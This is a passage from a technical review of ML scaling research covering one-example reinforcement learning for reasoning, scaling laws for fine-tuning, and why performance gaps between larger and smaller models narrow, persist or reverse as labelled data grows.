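Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other sciences in *One Sample to Rule Them All*. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 29.2 across several subjects after training on one prealgebra problem, compared with 25.0 after training on a selected set of over 1,000. The choice of problem mattered more here, since training on a geometry problem lowered the model's mathematics score from 20.4 to 15.5.

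### Does it teach, or only elicit?

A single problem about wind can't teach a model much mathematics. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model could already reason and that training brought this ability out. Their control experiments support this. When they rewarded the model for giving an answer in a readable format, whether right or wrong, its average score rose from 17.6 to 28.7, about 60% of the gain from rewarding correct answers on the full set.

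Putting the wind problem in the prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 22.4 to 37.4, which is 84% of the gain from reinforcement learning on the same problem. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share was only 45%. The stronger model needed less training to show abilities it already had, which doesn't mean it learned more from the training.

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one problem is enough on unfamiliar tasks. The table shows accuracy (%) with a problem chosen by Wang and colleagues' method.

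| Model and task | Before | One problem | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, logic puzzles | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Training on one problem was nearly enough only where the model was already good at the task. The chosen logic puzzle gave no training signal because neither model could solve it at the start. Wu and colleagues then tried puzzles that the models solved in 1 to 5 of 16 attempts. Both models learned to solve these and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types.

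Some of the Qwen results may reflect memorised test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with rewards unrelated to correctness. It improved greatly on MATH500, parts of which the base model could complete from memory, but only slightly on LiveMathBench, where there was no sign of memorisation. Wu and colleagues doubt that memorisation is the whole explanation. Random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2 to 53.6 on a set of tasks with invented operations, where they found no sign of memorisation.

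*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent evidence that reinforcement learning elicits skills the model already has. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 hard competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the untrained model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. However, the new skill could lie in the few substituted tokens, so the result doesn't prove that training taught the model nothing.

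However, training on the full set of logic puzzles raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, which is hard to explain as a change of format. Bansal and colleagues also found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model made it more likely to solve a school mathematics problem, both on a single attempt and at least once in 32 attempts. If training only made existing solutions more frequent, the 32-attempt score should have risen little, although 32 attempts can miss solutions that the base model finds once in a few hundred. The 32-attempt score fell when they applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning.

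## Why do performance gaps narrow as labelled data grows?

The performance gap between two models can narrow even while the stronger one still needs only a fraction of the weaker one's examples to reach the same score. It can also narrow because enough labelled examples make up for the advantage the stronger model got from pretraining, or because both models are close to the best score the test allows. Anyone choosing between a stronger model and more labels needs to know which of these is happening, and can't tell from the size of the gap alone.

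### Both models improve in proportion

The multiplicative law that Zhang and colleagues fitted to fine-tuning results predicts a shrinking gap but a constant data multiplier. For a weaker model with N_w parameters and a stronger one with N_s, it gives these losses after D examples:

weaker model's loss = A · N_w^(−α) · D^(−β) + E

stronger model's loss = A · N_s^(−α) · D^(−β) + E

Subtracting one from the other removes E and leaves

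gap = A · (N_w^(−α) − N_s^(−α)) · D^(−β)

Only the last factor depends on D, so the gap shrinks as D^(−β). The two curves share β and E, so the data multiplier m is the ratio of their remaining factors raised to the power 1/β:

m = (N_s / N_w)^(α/β)

For English–German translation with full tuning, the fitted values are A = 120,000, α = 0.52 and β = 0.15. They give a gap between models with 1 billion and 16 billion parameters of 0.34 at 100,000 examples and 0.19 at 4.5 million. At both points, the smaller model would need about 15,000 times as much data to match the larger one. Nobody could check that figure directly, because matching the larger model at 100,000 examples would take 1.5 billion sentence pairs.

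When both models have seen the same number of examples, the weaker model's loss falls faster because it has more reducible loss left, and this closes the gap. But when both models have the same loss, one more example lowers the stronger model's loss m times as much as the weaker model's, so in that sense the stronger model still learns more per example.

With exponents this small, the gap closes slowly. Halving it takes about 100 times as much data when β is 0.15, and about 2,900 times as much when β is 0.087, the value for summarisation. If a gap almost disappears over a thousandfold increase in data, either the exponent is much larger or something else is also narrowing the gap.

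Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, tested the multiplicative law on 12 kinds of text. They fine-tuned five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on 300,000 to 30 million tokens of each kind. The law's average error was 0.89% of the loss, compared with 1.36% for an additive law. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used an additive law for image classifiers in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*. The table gives the multiplier that the fitted exponents imply for a model twice the size.

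| Text | α (model size) | β (fine-tuning data) | Data multiplier for doubling the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics exercises | 0.06 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.12 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| GitHub code | 0.14 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| arXiv papers | 0.17 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| US court opinions | 0.19 | 0.05 | 14 |
| Wikipedia | 0.13 | 0.02 | 90 |

The Wikipedia figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 500, because the exponents were published to only two decimal places, but the contrast with the mathematics exercises is still large. Bethune and colleagues point out that the exercises differ greatly from the pretraining text, while Wikipedia resembles it. A larger model therefore seems to save the most data where pretraining has already covered the material. But the larger models also had more pretraining, roughly in proportion to their size, so the multipliers combine the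 effects of size and pretraining. The training data was also plain text rather than labelled examples.

### A head start that examples can replace

The multiplicative law can't describe a model that has had no fine-tuning. As D approaches zero, D^(−β) grows without limit and so does the predicted loss, whereas a pretrained model's real loss is finite. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, solve this by adding a term:

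loss = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

D_l, the *pre-learned data size*, represents how much of the task the model learned in pretraining. With no examples, the loss is B/D_l + E. The values of B, D_l, β and E can all differ between models.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on translation, summarisation and a mixed collection of instructions called FLAN. The training sets ranged from 200 to 1,638,400 examples, doubling at each step. They trained each model three times on each training-set size and searched for good training settings. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the loss fell slowly at first, then faster, and finally along a nearly straight line. The older law, (B/D^β + E)^α, can't produce this shape, because its curve can only get flatter as data grows. Its average error was 0.036 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.007 for the new law, although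 both laws have four adjustable values.

Two hypothetical models that differ only in D_l illustrate its effect on a performance gap. Both have B = 100, β = 0.5 and E = 0, but D_l is 10 for the weaker model and 100 for the stronger.

| Examples (D) | Weaker model's loss | Stronger model's loss | Examples the weaker model needs to match | Data multiplier | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.91 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |
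| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 36,100 | 3.6 | 26,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 1,188,100 | 1.2 | 188,100 |

Here the stronger model's advantage fades by both measures. When D is large, the gap shrinks as D^(−2β), faster than the D^(−β) of the multiplicative law, and the multiplier approaches 1.

In this example, pretraining contributes a fixed amount, D_l. The law adds D_l to D^β rather than to D, so D_l is not a number of examples. With β = 0.5, a D_l of 100 is equivalent to 10,000 labelled examples for a model without pretraining. The number of labels saved rises from 9,900 to 188,100 as D grows. If pretraining were equivalent to a fixed number of extra labelled examples, the number saved would stay constant and the multiplier would fall even faster.

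Real models probably differ in more than D_l. Lin and colleagues observed that stronger pretrained models reached the straight part of the curve with fewer examples, but under their formula for the turning point, a larger D_l alone would delay it. The stronger models must therefore also have had different values of B, β or E, and some of those differences can persist as data grows.

Their next result shows that an early lead can be a poor predictor of the final one. They tried several ways of predicting how well each model would do after fine-tuning on the whole dataset. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

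| Prediction based on | FLAN | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.21 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Performance before fine-tuning | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.49 |
| Performance after fine-tuning on 1/512 of the data | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Performance after fine-tuning on 1/8 of the data | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Extending the straight part of the curve from 1/512 of the data | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

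If all 30 models had shared the same β and E and differed only in a constant factor, the best model on a small subset would also have been the best on the full set. But in one comparison of four models, the 256-million-parameter Cerebras-GPT led with about 10,000 examples, while the 124-million-parameter LaMini-GPT was ahead on the full set.

These correlations come from models that varied in size, architecture and pretraining. They would probably be higher within a single model family. The loss was also averaged per token, so it isn't strictly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

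Later work has kept the shape of the law. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) derives the law from an ordinary pretraining law by dropping the term for model size and adding D_l. In *LENSLLM*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace D_l with a number calculated from the model's initial errors and how training changes them, and report better predictions of which model will do best. However, their number grows when the model starts further from the right answers, whereas D_l should shrink. Their success therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the idea that D_l measures prior knowledge.

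### How much data is pretraining worth?

Hernandez and colleagues measured the head start in characters of Python code. After a pretrained model has trained on D_F characters, the *effective data transferred*, D_T, is the number of extra characters that an equal-sized model without pretraining needs to match its loss. For models pretrained on ordinary text, with N parameters, they found

D_T = 19,000 · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

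This law holds only while fine-tuning data is scarce, which they define as at most a tenth of the data needed for 99% of the best attainable performance. The data multiplier is then

(D_F + D_T) / D_F ≈ 19,000 · N^0.38 / D_F^0.82

With an exponent of 0.18, ten times as much Python raises D_T by only about 50%, so the multiplier falls because D_F grows faster than D_T. If the exponent were 0, D_T would be the same however much Python the model was fine-tuned on. If it were 1, D_T would grow in proportion to D_F and the multiplier would stay constant. Pretraining therefore behaves much more like a fixed amount of extra data than a constant multiplier.

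The formula can be off by a factor of two. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of data, it gives a multiplier of about 475, but the measured curves gave about 1,000.

When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the constant rose from 19,000 to 210,000 and the exponent fell to 0.096. More relevant pretraining therefore substituted for more fine-tuning data, and the amount it substituted for changed less as the fine-tuning set grew.

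The benefit of pretraining could have come entirely from stray Python in the pretraining text. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added a known amount of Python, 0.3% of the text, which was about as much as seemed needed to explain the larger models' performance before fine-tuning. If stray Python had explained that performance, the addition should have doubled the effective amount of Python. The effective amount rose 4.5-fold, so most of the benefit came from the other text.

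These multipliers measure the effect of pretraining, but the formula also covers model size. When data was scarce, models trained from scratch stopped improving with size, so two pretrained models with the same effective data should reach about the same loss. By the formula, a model ten times larger then needs roughly a hundredth as much Python to match a smaller one, however much the smaller one uses. The experiments therefore suggest that the advantage of pretraining over training from scratch fades as data grows, while a larger pretrained model keeps the same multiplier over a smaller one.

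This inference is less certain than the law, because Hernandez and colleagues could not find a good general formula for the models trained from scratch. On the smallest datasets, training also ended before the learning rate reached its planned peak, which could have distorted the largest multipliers.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked at other data. He took copies of one model with 2.8 billion parameters, saved at 15 points during its pretraining, and fine-tuned them on biographies from a fictional world, recent mathematics papers, a statistics textbook, emails from the company Enron and the genome of a cat. His law is

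loss = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps and f the amount of fine-tuning data. G, the *transfer gap*, is the part of the bracket that remains after unlimited pretraining. Barnett borrowed the formula from Mikami and colleagues (2021), who proposed it for image recognition in *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer*.

Under this law, the amounts of data that two saved copies of the model need differ by a constant factor, equal to the ratio of their brackets raised to the power 1/β. On the fictional biographies, the fitted values imply that the final copy, saved after 143,000 steps, needed about a seventieth as much data as a copy saved after 1,000. They also imply that unlimited further pretraining would reduce the data needed by only about another 14%. On the mathematics papers, it would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 40, but that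 estimate is very uncertain because the plausible range for G includes zero.

The form of the law Barnett fitted makes the multiplier constant, so his study does not replicate the falling multiplier that Hernandez and colleagues found. He tried many other formulas, and none predicted results outside the fitted range much better. The studies also differ because Barnett compared more pretraining with less, while Hernandez and colleagues compared pretraining with none.

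### What a better prior can save

Probability theory gives another reason for an early lead to fade. Suppose a learner starts with a list of possible rules for labelling examples and gives each rule a prior probability, which is p for the true rule. The learner predicts each label by averaging the rules' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. After seeing the label, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' theorem.

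The probability that the learner gives to a whole sequence of labels is a sum over all the rules. The true rule's share of that sum is p times the probability it gives to the sequence, and no other share is negative. Therefore

learner's probability for the labels ≥ p · true rule's probability for the labels

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Taking negative logarithms of both sides turns the inequality into

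learner's total loss ≤ true rule's total loss + log(1/p)

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives this bound in much the same way. The learner's total extra loss from not knowing the rule at the start is at most log(1/p), however many examples follow.

Suppose a weaker model gives the true rule a prior probability of one in a million and a stronger model gives it one in a hundred. With natural logarithms, their total extra losses are at most 13.8 and 4.6. Once the examples have singled out the true rule, both models' extra losses have almost exactly reached these limits, so the stronger model's total is about 9.2 lower. This difference persists as more examples arrive, but its average per example falls from 0.092 over 100 examples to 0.00092 over 10,000.

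The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The true rule is on the learner's list. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* assumes a known, discrete set of possibilities that includes the true one. If the list lacks the true rule, the bound still holds relative to any rule on it, but the two models may then have different best rules and different final losses.
- The learner updates exactly by Bayes' theorem. Fine-tuning adjusts weights step by step and may do so inefficiently.
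- The loss is log loss, added up over examples that the learner predicts before seeing their labels. A test after training measures one point on the curve, not the total.

The bound also changes when the rule contains quantities that can take any value, such as the weight to give each word. With d such quantities, the total extra loss after D examples grows roughly as (d/2) · log D, a rate given in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024). If pretraining leaves a stronger model with four quantities to learn and a weaker one with ten, the gap in total extra loss between them grows as 3 · log D, reaching about 14 after 100 examples and 28 after 10,000. The total gap no longer has a limit, but the average gap per example shrinks quickly, from about 0.14 to 0.003.

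Measured learning curves don't fit a bounded saving well. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds up a model's extra loss as the area between its learning curve and its final loss. If the reducible loss is c · D^(−β), with β below 1, that area is

c · β/(1 − β) · D^(1−β)

The area under one model's curve grows without limit as labelled data increases. With β = 0.15, ten times as much data makes it about seven times larger. Under the multiplicative law, the area between two models' curves grows at the same rate. Under Lin and colleagues' law, for models that differ only in D_l, that area has a limit only if β is above 0.5. Barnett's fitted values of β were lower, between 0.06 and 0.23.

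One plausible explanation is that translating or writing code depends on a huge number of small regularities rather than a single rule. The rare ones appear only in large datasets, so the model still has new things to learn as the data grows. The Bayesian account probably suits a narrow classification task with a simple rule much better.

Researchers can measure a similar total for real models. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) record the loss on each training example before the model first trains on it. They add up these losses and subtract the final model's average test loss times the number of training examples. The result, the *excess description length*, estimates how much generalisable information the model has absorbed. It is close to zero for random labels, because they contain nothing that helps with new cases.

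Comparing models with this measure requires care because each model's total is calculated relative to its own final loss. A stronger model may have a small total because it had little left to learn, and the total excludes any advantage it still has at the end. Donoway and colleagues also show that learning the answer format can cause a brief early drop in loss that is separate from learning the task. Some of an early gap may therefore close once the weaker model learns the format.

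### Ceilings and the choice of metric

The effect of label noise on performance gaps depends on where the noise is. Suppose 10% of the answers in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random. A perfect model would score 90%, and a true lead of 10 points would show up as 8. This noise shrinks every gap by a fifth, whatever the number of training examples, so it can't cause gaps to narrow as training data grows. It does make small gaps harder to detect.

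In log loss, the same noise raises the irreducible loss by up to 0.33. Estimates of the irreducible loss vary too much to correct for this reliably. For Enron emails, Bethune and colleagues' fit gives 0.00 and Barnett's gives 1.37. Their models split text into tokens differently, but that can't plausibly explain the whole difference. The 0.00 estimate is also too low, because nobody could predict every word of an email with certainty.

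A performance gap can be small because the data contains little that a model can learn. Barnett expected pretraining on text to transfer poorly to the cat genome, but the fitted transfer gap was only 0.55, which he attributes to the genome's high irreducible loss of 2.68. Two models can score almost equally on such data because neither can predict much of it, so their similar scores are weak evidence of how they would compare on a task with more to learn.

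On an easy test, sampling error can hide a stronger model's lasting advantage. If a weaker model's error rate falls from 20% to 2% while a stronger model's falls from 10% to 1%, the stronger model still makes half as many mistakes, but its lead in accuracy drops from 10 points to 1. On a test with 1,000 questions, that lead has a standard error of about half a point if the models' mistakes are independent, so it is barely detectable. With 100 questions, the standard error would be larger than the lead, and the test could not reliably detect it.

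Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a model is. If one model gives every right answer a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.99, both score 100%, but their log losses are 0.51 and 0.01. Judged by accuracy alone, the gap would seem to have closed. Log loss can mislead in the other direction, because giving the correct answer a probability of 0.001 on a single example adds 6.9 to the total. A model that is usually right but occasionally far too confident can therefore have a worse log loss than a less accurate model.

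Measuring the gap by amount of data avoids some of these problems. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that effective data might give smoother trends than accuracy on practical tasks. But they found the measure unreliable when data was plentiful, because the curves almost overlapped. When β is 0.15, a 5% error in the reducible loss changes the multiplier by nearly 40%. Near a ceiling, the horizontal distance between two curves can therefore be large but almost impossible to measure.

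### Telling a lasting multiplier from a fixed stock

Results at a single training-set size can't distinguish the two explanations. In the worked example for Lin and colleagues' law, the stronger model did as well with 100 examples as the weaker one did with 10,000. A multiplier that stayed at one hundred as data grew would have given the same result. The explanations predict different results as soon as the stronger model gets more than 100 examples.

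| Stronger model's examples | Weaker model's examples to match, with a lasting multiplier | Weaker model's examples to match, with a fixed stock |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 14,800 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 36,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,188,100 |

A researcher can run this test by measuring the data multiplier at several losses, which doesn't require estimating the irreducible loss if both models share it. When the irreducible loss is subtracted and the results are plotted on logarithmic axes, a lasting multiplier produces two parallel lines, while a fixed stock produces curves that start at different heights and merge.

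A stronger model can have both a head start and a smaller B in Lin and colleagues' law. If its B is half the weaker model's and β is 0.5, the multiplier falls from its early peak but levels off at 4 instead of 1. The curve has to extend well beyond the point where the head start stops mattering, or the advantage will seem to vanish. It also has to start early enough. In the worked example, the multiplier has already fallen to about 1.7 by 100,000 examples, so a curve that started there would miss most of the fall.

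Zhang and colleagues' training sets for full tuning started there, or at a million for English–Chinese. Their constant multipliers could therefore be what remained after a much larger advantage with less data had faded. Lin and colleagues started at 200 examples, but they fitted a separate curve to each model and left the effect of model size for later work.

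## When does the gap stay open, widen or reverse?

Most of the evidence for narrowing gaps comes from fine-tuning, where both models start out pretrained. Models trained from scratch often follow a different law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and fitted

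loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The second term depends only on the model's size, and the third shrinks as data grows.

For a weaker and a stronger model trained on the same data, the third term cancels:

gap = A · (N_w^(−α) − N_s^(−α))

The expression for the gap does not include D, the amount of data, so adding data cannot close it. Each model has a capacity limit, which is the lowest loss it can reach at its size.

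Suppose the size term is 0.3 for the weaker model and 0.2 for the stronger, and the data term is 10/√D for both. The gap in loss is then 0.1 at every D, but the data multiplier grows as D increases.

| Stronger model's examples | Weaker model's loss above E | Stronger model's loss above E | Examples the weaker model needs to match | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 123 | 1.2 |
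| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 2,139 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 58,284 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 | no amount is enough | infinite |

At 10,000 examples the stronger model reaches 0.3, which the weaker one can approach but never reach, however many examples it gets. If the stronger model had only a head start that examples could replace, the multiplier would instead fall towards 1. For fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues found that an additive law fitted almost as well as the multiplicative one, so some fine-tuning gaps may never close completely.

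A reader of statistics textbooks would expect a third pattern, in which the larger model does worse than the smaller one on small datasets and better on large ones. A flexible model can fit a few examples in many ways, most of them wrong, while a rigid model has fewer ways to go wrong but can't represent a complicated rule. The additive law has no such crossover, because its data term is the same for every model size.

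The models that Hernandez and colleagues trained from scratch on Python fall somewhere in between. Larger models had no advantage until there was enough data. The team tried an older law with this shape, but it did not fit well. The law adds a size term to a data term and raises the sum to a power below 1. When data is scarce, the data term dominates and models of all sizes score about the same. As data grows, the gap between sizes widens towards a fixed limit.

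### How much larger is too large to catch?

A small model with unlimited data might match a larger one trained on limited data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to divide the larger model's lead into a part that a smaller model can recover by training on more data and a part that requires more parameters.

The additive law gives the dividing line. If a developer splits a fixed computing budget between size and data in the best way, the data term ends up α/β times as large as the size term. The larger model's reducible loss is then (1 + α/β) · A/N_s^α. The smaller model's, with unlimited data, is A/N_w^α. The smaller model can't catch up if

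(N_s / N_w)^α > 1 + α/β

With the exponents that Huang and colleagues quote, 0.46 for size and 0.51 for data, this happens once the larger model has about four times as many parameters. Lower exponents would raise the threshold. Huang and colleagues also warn that power laws may not hold all the way to infinite data, so the calculation is a reason to look for a capacity limit but doesn't prove that one exists.

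### Rare tasks in a crowded training set

Huang and colleagues first looked for that limit in a simple network trained on 32 regression tasks at once, some common and some rare. Each task depends on several features, each less important than the one before. They proved that the best network with room for N features keeps the N features with the highest *utility*, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance.

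For example, one task might make up 95% of the data and another 5%, with the importance of each task's features falling as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task, while a network with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature. More data doesn't help the smaller network learn the rare task, because the proportions stay the same.

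In the experiments, widening the network mainly improved performance on the rare tasks. Training for up to ten times as long did not reduce the loss further. Every task was simple enough for the networks to represent, so they failed on the rare ones because of competition from the other tasks.

Huang and colleagues then pretrained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They planted two invented tasks in the text: comparing tokens by a hidden order and adding them in modular arithmetic. Each task had 10,000 possible questions, and they kept half for testing. The planted questions ranged in frequency from about 1,000 in every training batch to one in every ten batches.

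The larger models learned the rarer tasks much better, on both training and test questions. On modular addition, only larger models that saw the task frequently moved from memorising answers to solving new questions.

Forgetting seems to explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues found that models learned less when they saw a bunch of 100 questions every 100 batches than when they saw one question per batch, although the total number of questions was the same. Larger models retained more between bunches. In the 20-million-parameter model, the weight updates from ordinary text overlapped at random with the direction that mattered for the planted task, with an average similarity of 0.10 (1 means identical). The average was almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model.

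The OLMo runs all lasted about 50,000 steps, so they can't show whether the small models would have learned the rare tasks eventually. The evidence for a permanent limit therefore comes from the simple network. Huang and colleagues also tested only two artificial tasks and no models above 4 billion parameters.

This account is consistent with the narrowing seen in fine-tuning. A fine-tuning set usually contains one task, so a small model can devote its updates to that task instead of spreading them across everything on the internet. Huang and colleagues note that later training can teach small models tasks they missed in pretraining. A gap that stays open in pretraining may therefore close after fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled examples.

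### Harder examples can favour the larger model

Even in fine-tuning, the choice of examples can help one model more than another. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) collected solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems from two large models. For each problem and each student model, they picked either the solution the student already gave the highest probability (easy data) or the one it gave the lowest (hard data). The table gives the average score (%) over their ten tests after one and five passes through the data.

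| Student | Easy, one pass | Hard, one pass | Easy, five passes | Hard, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.8 | 13.3 | 23.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 29.7 | 18.7 | 32.1 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 35.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.9 | 38.3 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.6 | 64.7 | 69.6 | 71.1 |

After one pass through the training data, every student model did better with easy data. After five passes, the two largest did better with hard data, while the three smallest still did better with easy data. The 1.5-billion-parameter model tended to repeat the question or get stuck repeating a wrong answer when trained on hard data.

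The larger models do only 1.0 and 1.5 points better with hard data. For each model and test, Dang and colleagues also reported the best score from 20 saved versions, which inflates all the scores. The students differ in more than size, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are from the same generation and show the same reversal.

With hard data, the gap between the smallest and largest students grew from 51 to 56 points over the extra passes, while with easy data it stayed at about 46 or 47. But the 3-billion-parameter model kept pace with the largest on hard data. Extra passes also don't add new examples, so this is only suggestive evidence that difficult data widens gaps. The results do mean that a dataset chosen to suit a strong model can make a weak one look like a worse learner than it is.

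### Facts that the labels do not contain

In *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) compared the value of labels with the value of parameters across several kinds of task. They fine-tuned Google's T5 language model at four sizes (77 million, 250 million, 800 million and 3 billion parameters) on 32, 128, 512 or 2,048 examples of each of 12 tasks. They drew five random training sets of each size and tried eight combinations of settings, for a total of 7,680 training runs.

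In classification, multiple choice and *extractive* question answering, where the model finds the answer in a given passage, both more labelled examples and more parameters helped. The 800-million-parameter model with four times the data almost always came close to the 3-billion-parameter one. In *open* question answering, where the model gets only the question, adding labelled examples hardly mattered. On TriviaQA, going from 32 examples to 2,048 changed the score by less than 2 points. Going from 250 million to 800 million parameters roughly doubled the score, and the next size up roughly doubled it again.

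Datasets can differ in more than question format, so Kirstain and colleagues put one dataset, Natural Questions, into all three formats. The table compares the smallest and largest models by F1, which here measures word overlap with the right answer.

| Format | Examples | 77 million | 3 billion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 32 | 47.6 | 77.1 | 29.5 |
| | 2,048 | 58.7 | 82.0 | 23.3 |
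| Multiple choice | 32 | 14.5 | 64.2 | 49.7 |
| | 2,048 | 52.5 | 75.4 | 22.9 |
| Open | 32 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 13.7 |
| | 2,048 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 |

The gap more than halves in the multiple-choice format but barely moves in the open format. Even each model's three-point open-format gain may come largely from repeated answers, since 11.7% of the test answers also appeared in the training sets of 2,048 examples.

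Kirstain and colleagues explain the difference with a question about the capital of Micronesia. If the options are Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir, a model can rule out the two famous cities and guess between the other two. It can learn that strategy from a few hundred examples. Without options, the model has to know that the answer is Palikir, and it can't learn that from labelled questions about other countries. Facts like this probably resemble the rare tasks in Huang's experiments, since each appears in only a few places in the pretraining text and larger models retain more of them.

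They also compared the 800-million-parameter T5 with GPT-3, which has over 200 times as many parameters. GPT-3 had at most 64 examples in its prompt.

| Test | T5, 32 examples | T5, 128 | T5, 512 | T5, 2,048 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 65.0 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| RTE | 68.2 | 72.9 | 79.1 | 86.3 | 72.9 |
| SQuAD 2 (extractive) | 39.4 | 55.3 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 69.8 |
| DROP (extractive) | 23.8 | 26.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
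| Natural Questions (open) | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA (open) | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 71.2 |

On BoolQ, 96 additional labels raised T5 from 65.0 to 77.0, within half a point of GPT-3, but on TriviaQA T5 was still 60 points behind GPT-3 after 2,016 additional labels. The models differed in method as well as size, since T5 was fine-tuned and GPT-3 was only prompted, but the difference in method can't explain why T5 caught up on four tests and made almost no progress on the other two.

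These models date from 2019 to 2021, so the exact label counts are a poor guide to current models. The practical suggestion is more likely to still apply. Letting a small model search for a relevant passage turns an open question into an extractive one, where more labels can again make up for fewer parameters.

### When the larger model starts behind

The paper that introduced BERT (Devlin et al., 2018) is an early example of the opposite of the textbook pattern. Devlin and colleagues wrote that the large version, with 340 million parameters, beat the 110-million-parameter base version on every task, especially those with very little training data. Their results only partly support the claim about small datasets. The large version led by 8.4 points on judging whether sentences are grammatical (8,500 examples) and by 3.7 on RTE, which tests whether one text implies another (2,500 examples).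 But it led by less than a point on two other small datasets, and by 0.9 to 2.2 points on the four largest.

Devlin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the large version was sometimes unstable on small datasets. They therefore ran it several times and kept the run that did best on a development set, which may have inflated the large version's results.

Later work traced much of this instability to the training method. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, 48% of runs of the large version on RTE scored below 55%, close to guessing. The standard software had left out a correction in Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each weight update, so early updates were too large. On a small dataset, training could end before the effect wore off. Restoring the correction greatly reduced the variation between runs. Training for longer also helped, raising accuracy with 1,000 MNLI examples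 from 52.2% after three passes to 67.5%.

Resetting BERT's top layers to random values before fine-tuning worked almost as well on MNLI, reaching 66.4% in three passes. Those layers had apparently become so specialised for pretraining that they slowed learning during fine-tuning.

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* reports no such instability in the base version. In failed runs of the large version, the updates to the lower layers shrank almost to nothing, and the model never learned even its training examples. This kind of reversal is a failure of optimisation that better training can remove. The same may be true of the reversal that Aina and colleagues saw on star ratings.

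#### Solar panels in Madagascar

A more recent reversal comes from image recognition. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026), in *When Bigger is Worse*, trained five sizes of the object detector YOLO11 to find rooftop solar panels in drone photographs from Madagascar. They used between 10% and 100% of the training images, at three resolutions, and repeated each combination three times, for 180 runs. The table gives detection scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all amounts of data.

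| Image size (pixels) | 2.6 million parameters | 9.5 million | 20.1 million | 25.4 million | 57 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 416 | 0.409 | 0.421 | 0.419 | 0.399 | 0.413 |
| 640 | 0.433 | 0.441 | 0.436 | 0.413 | 0.429 |
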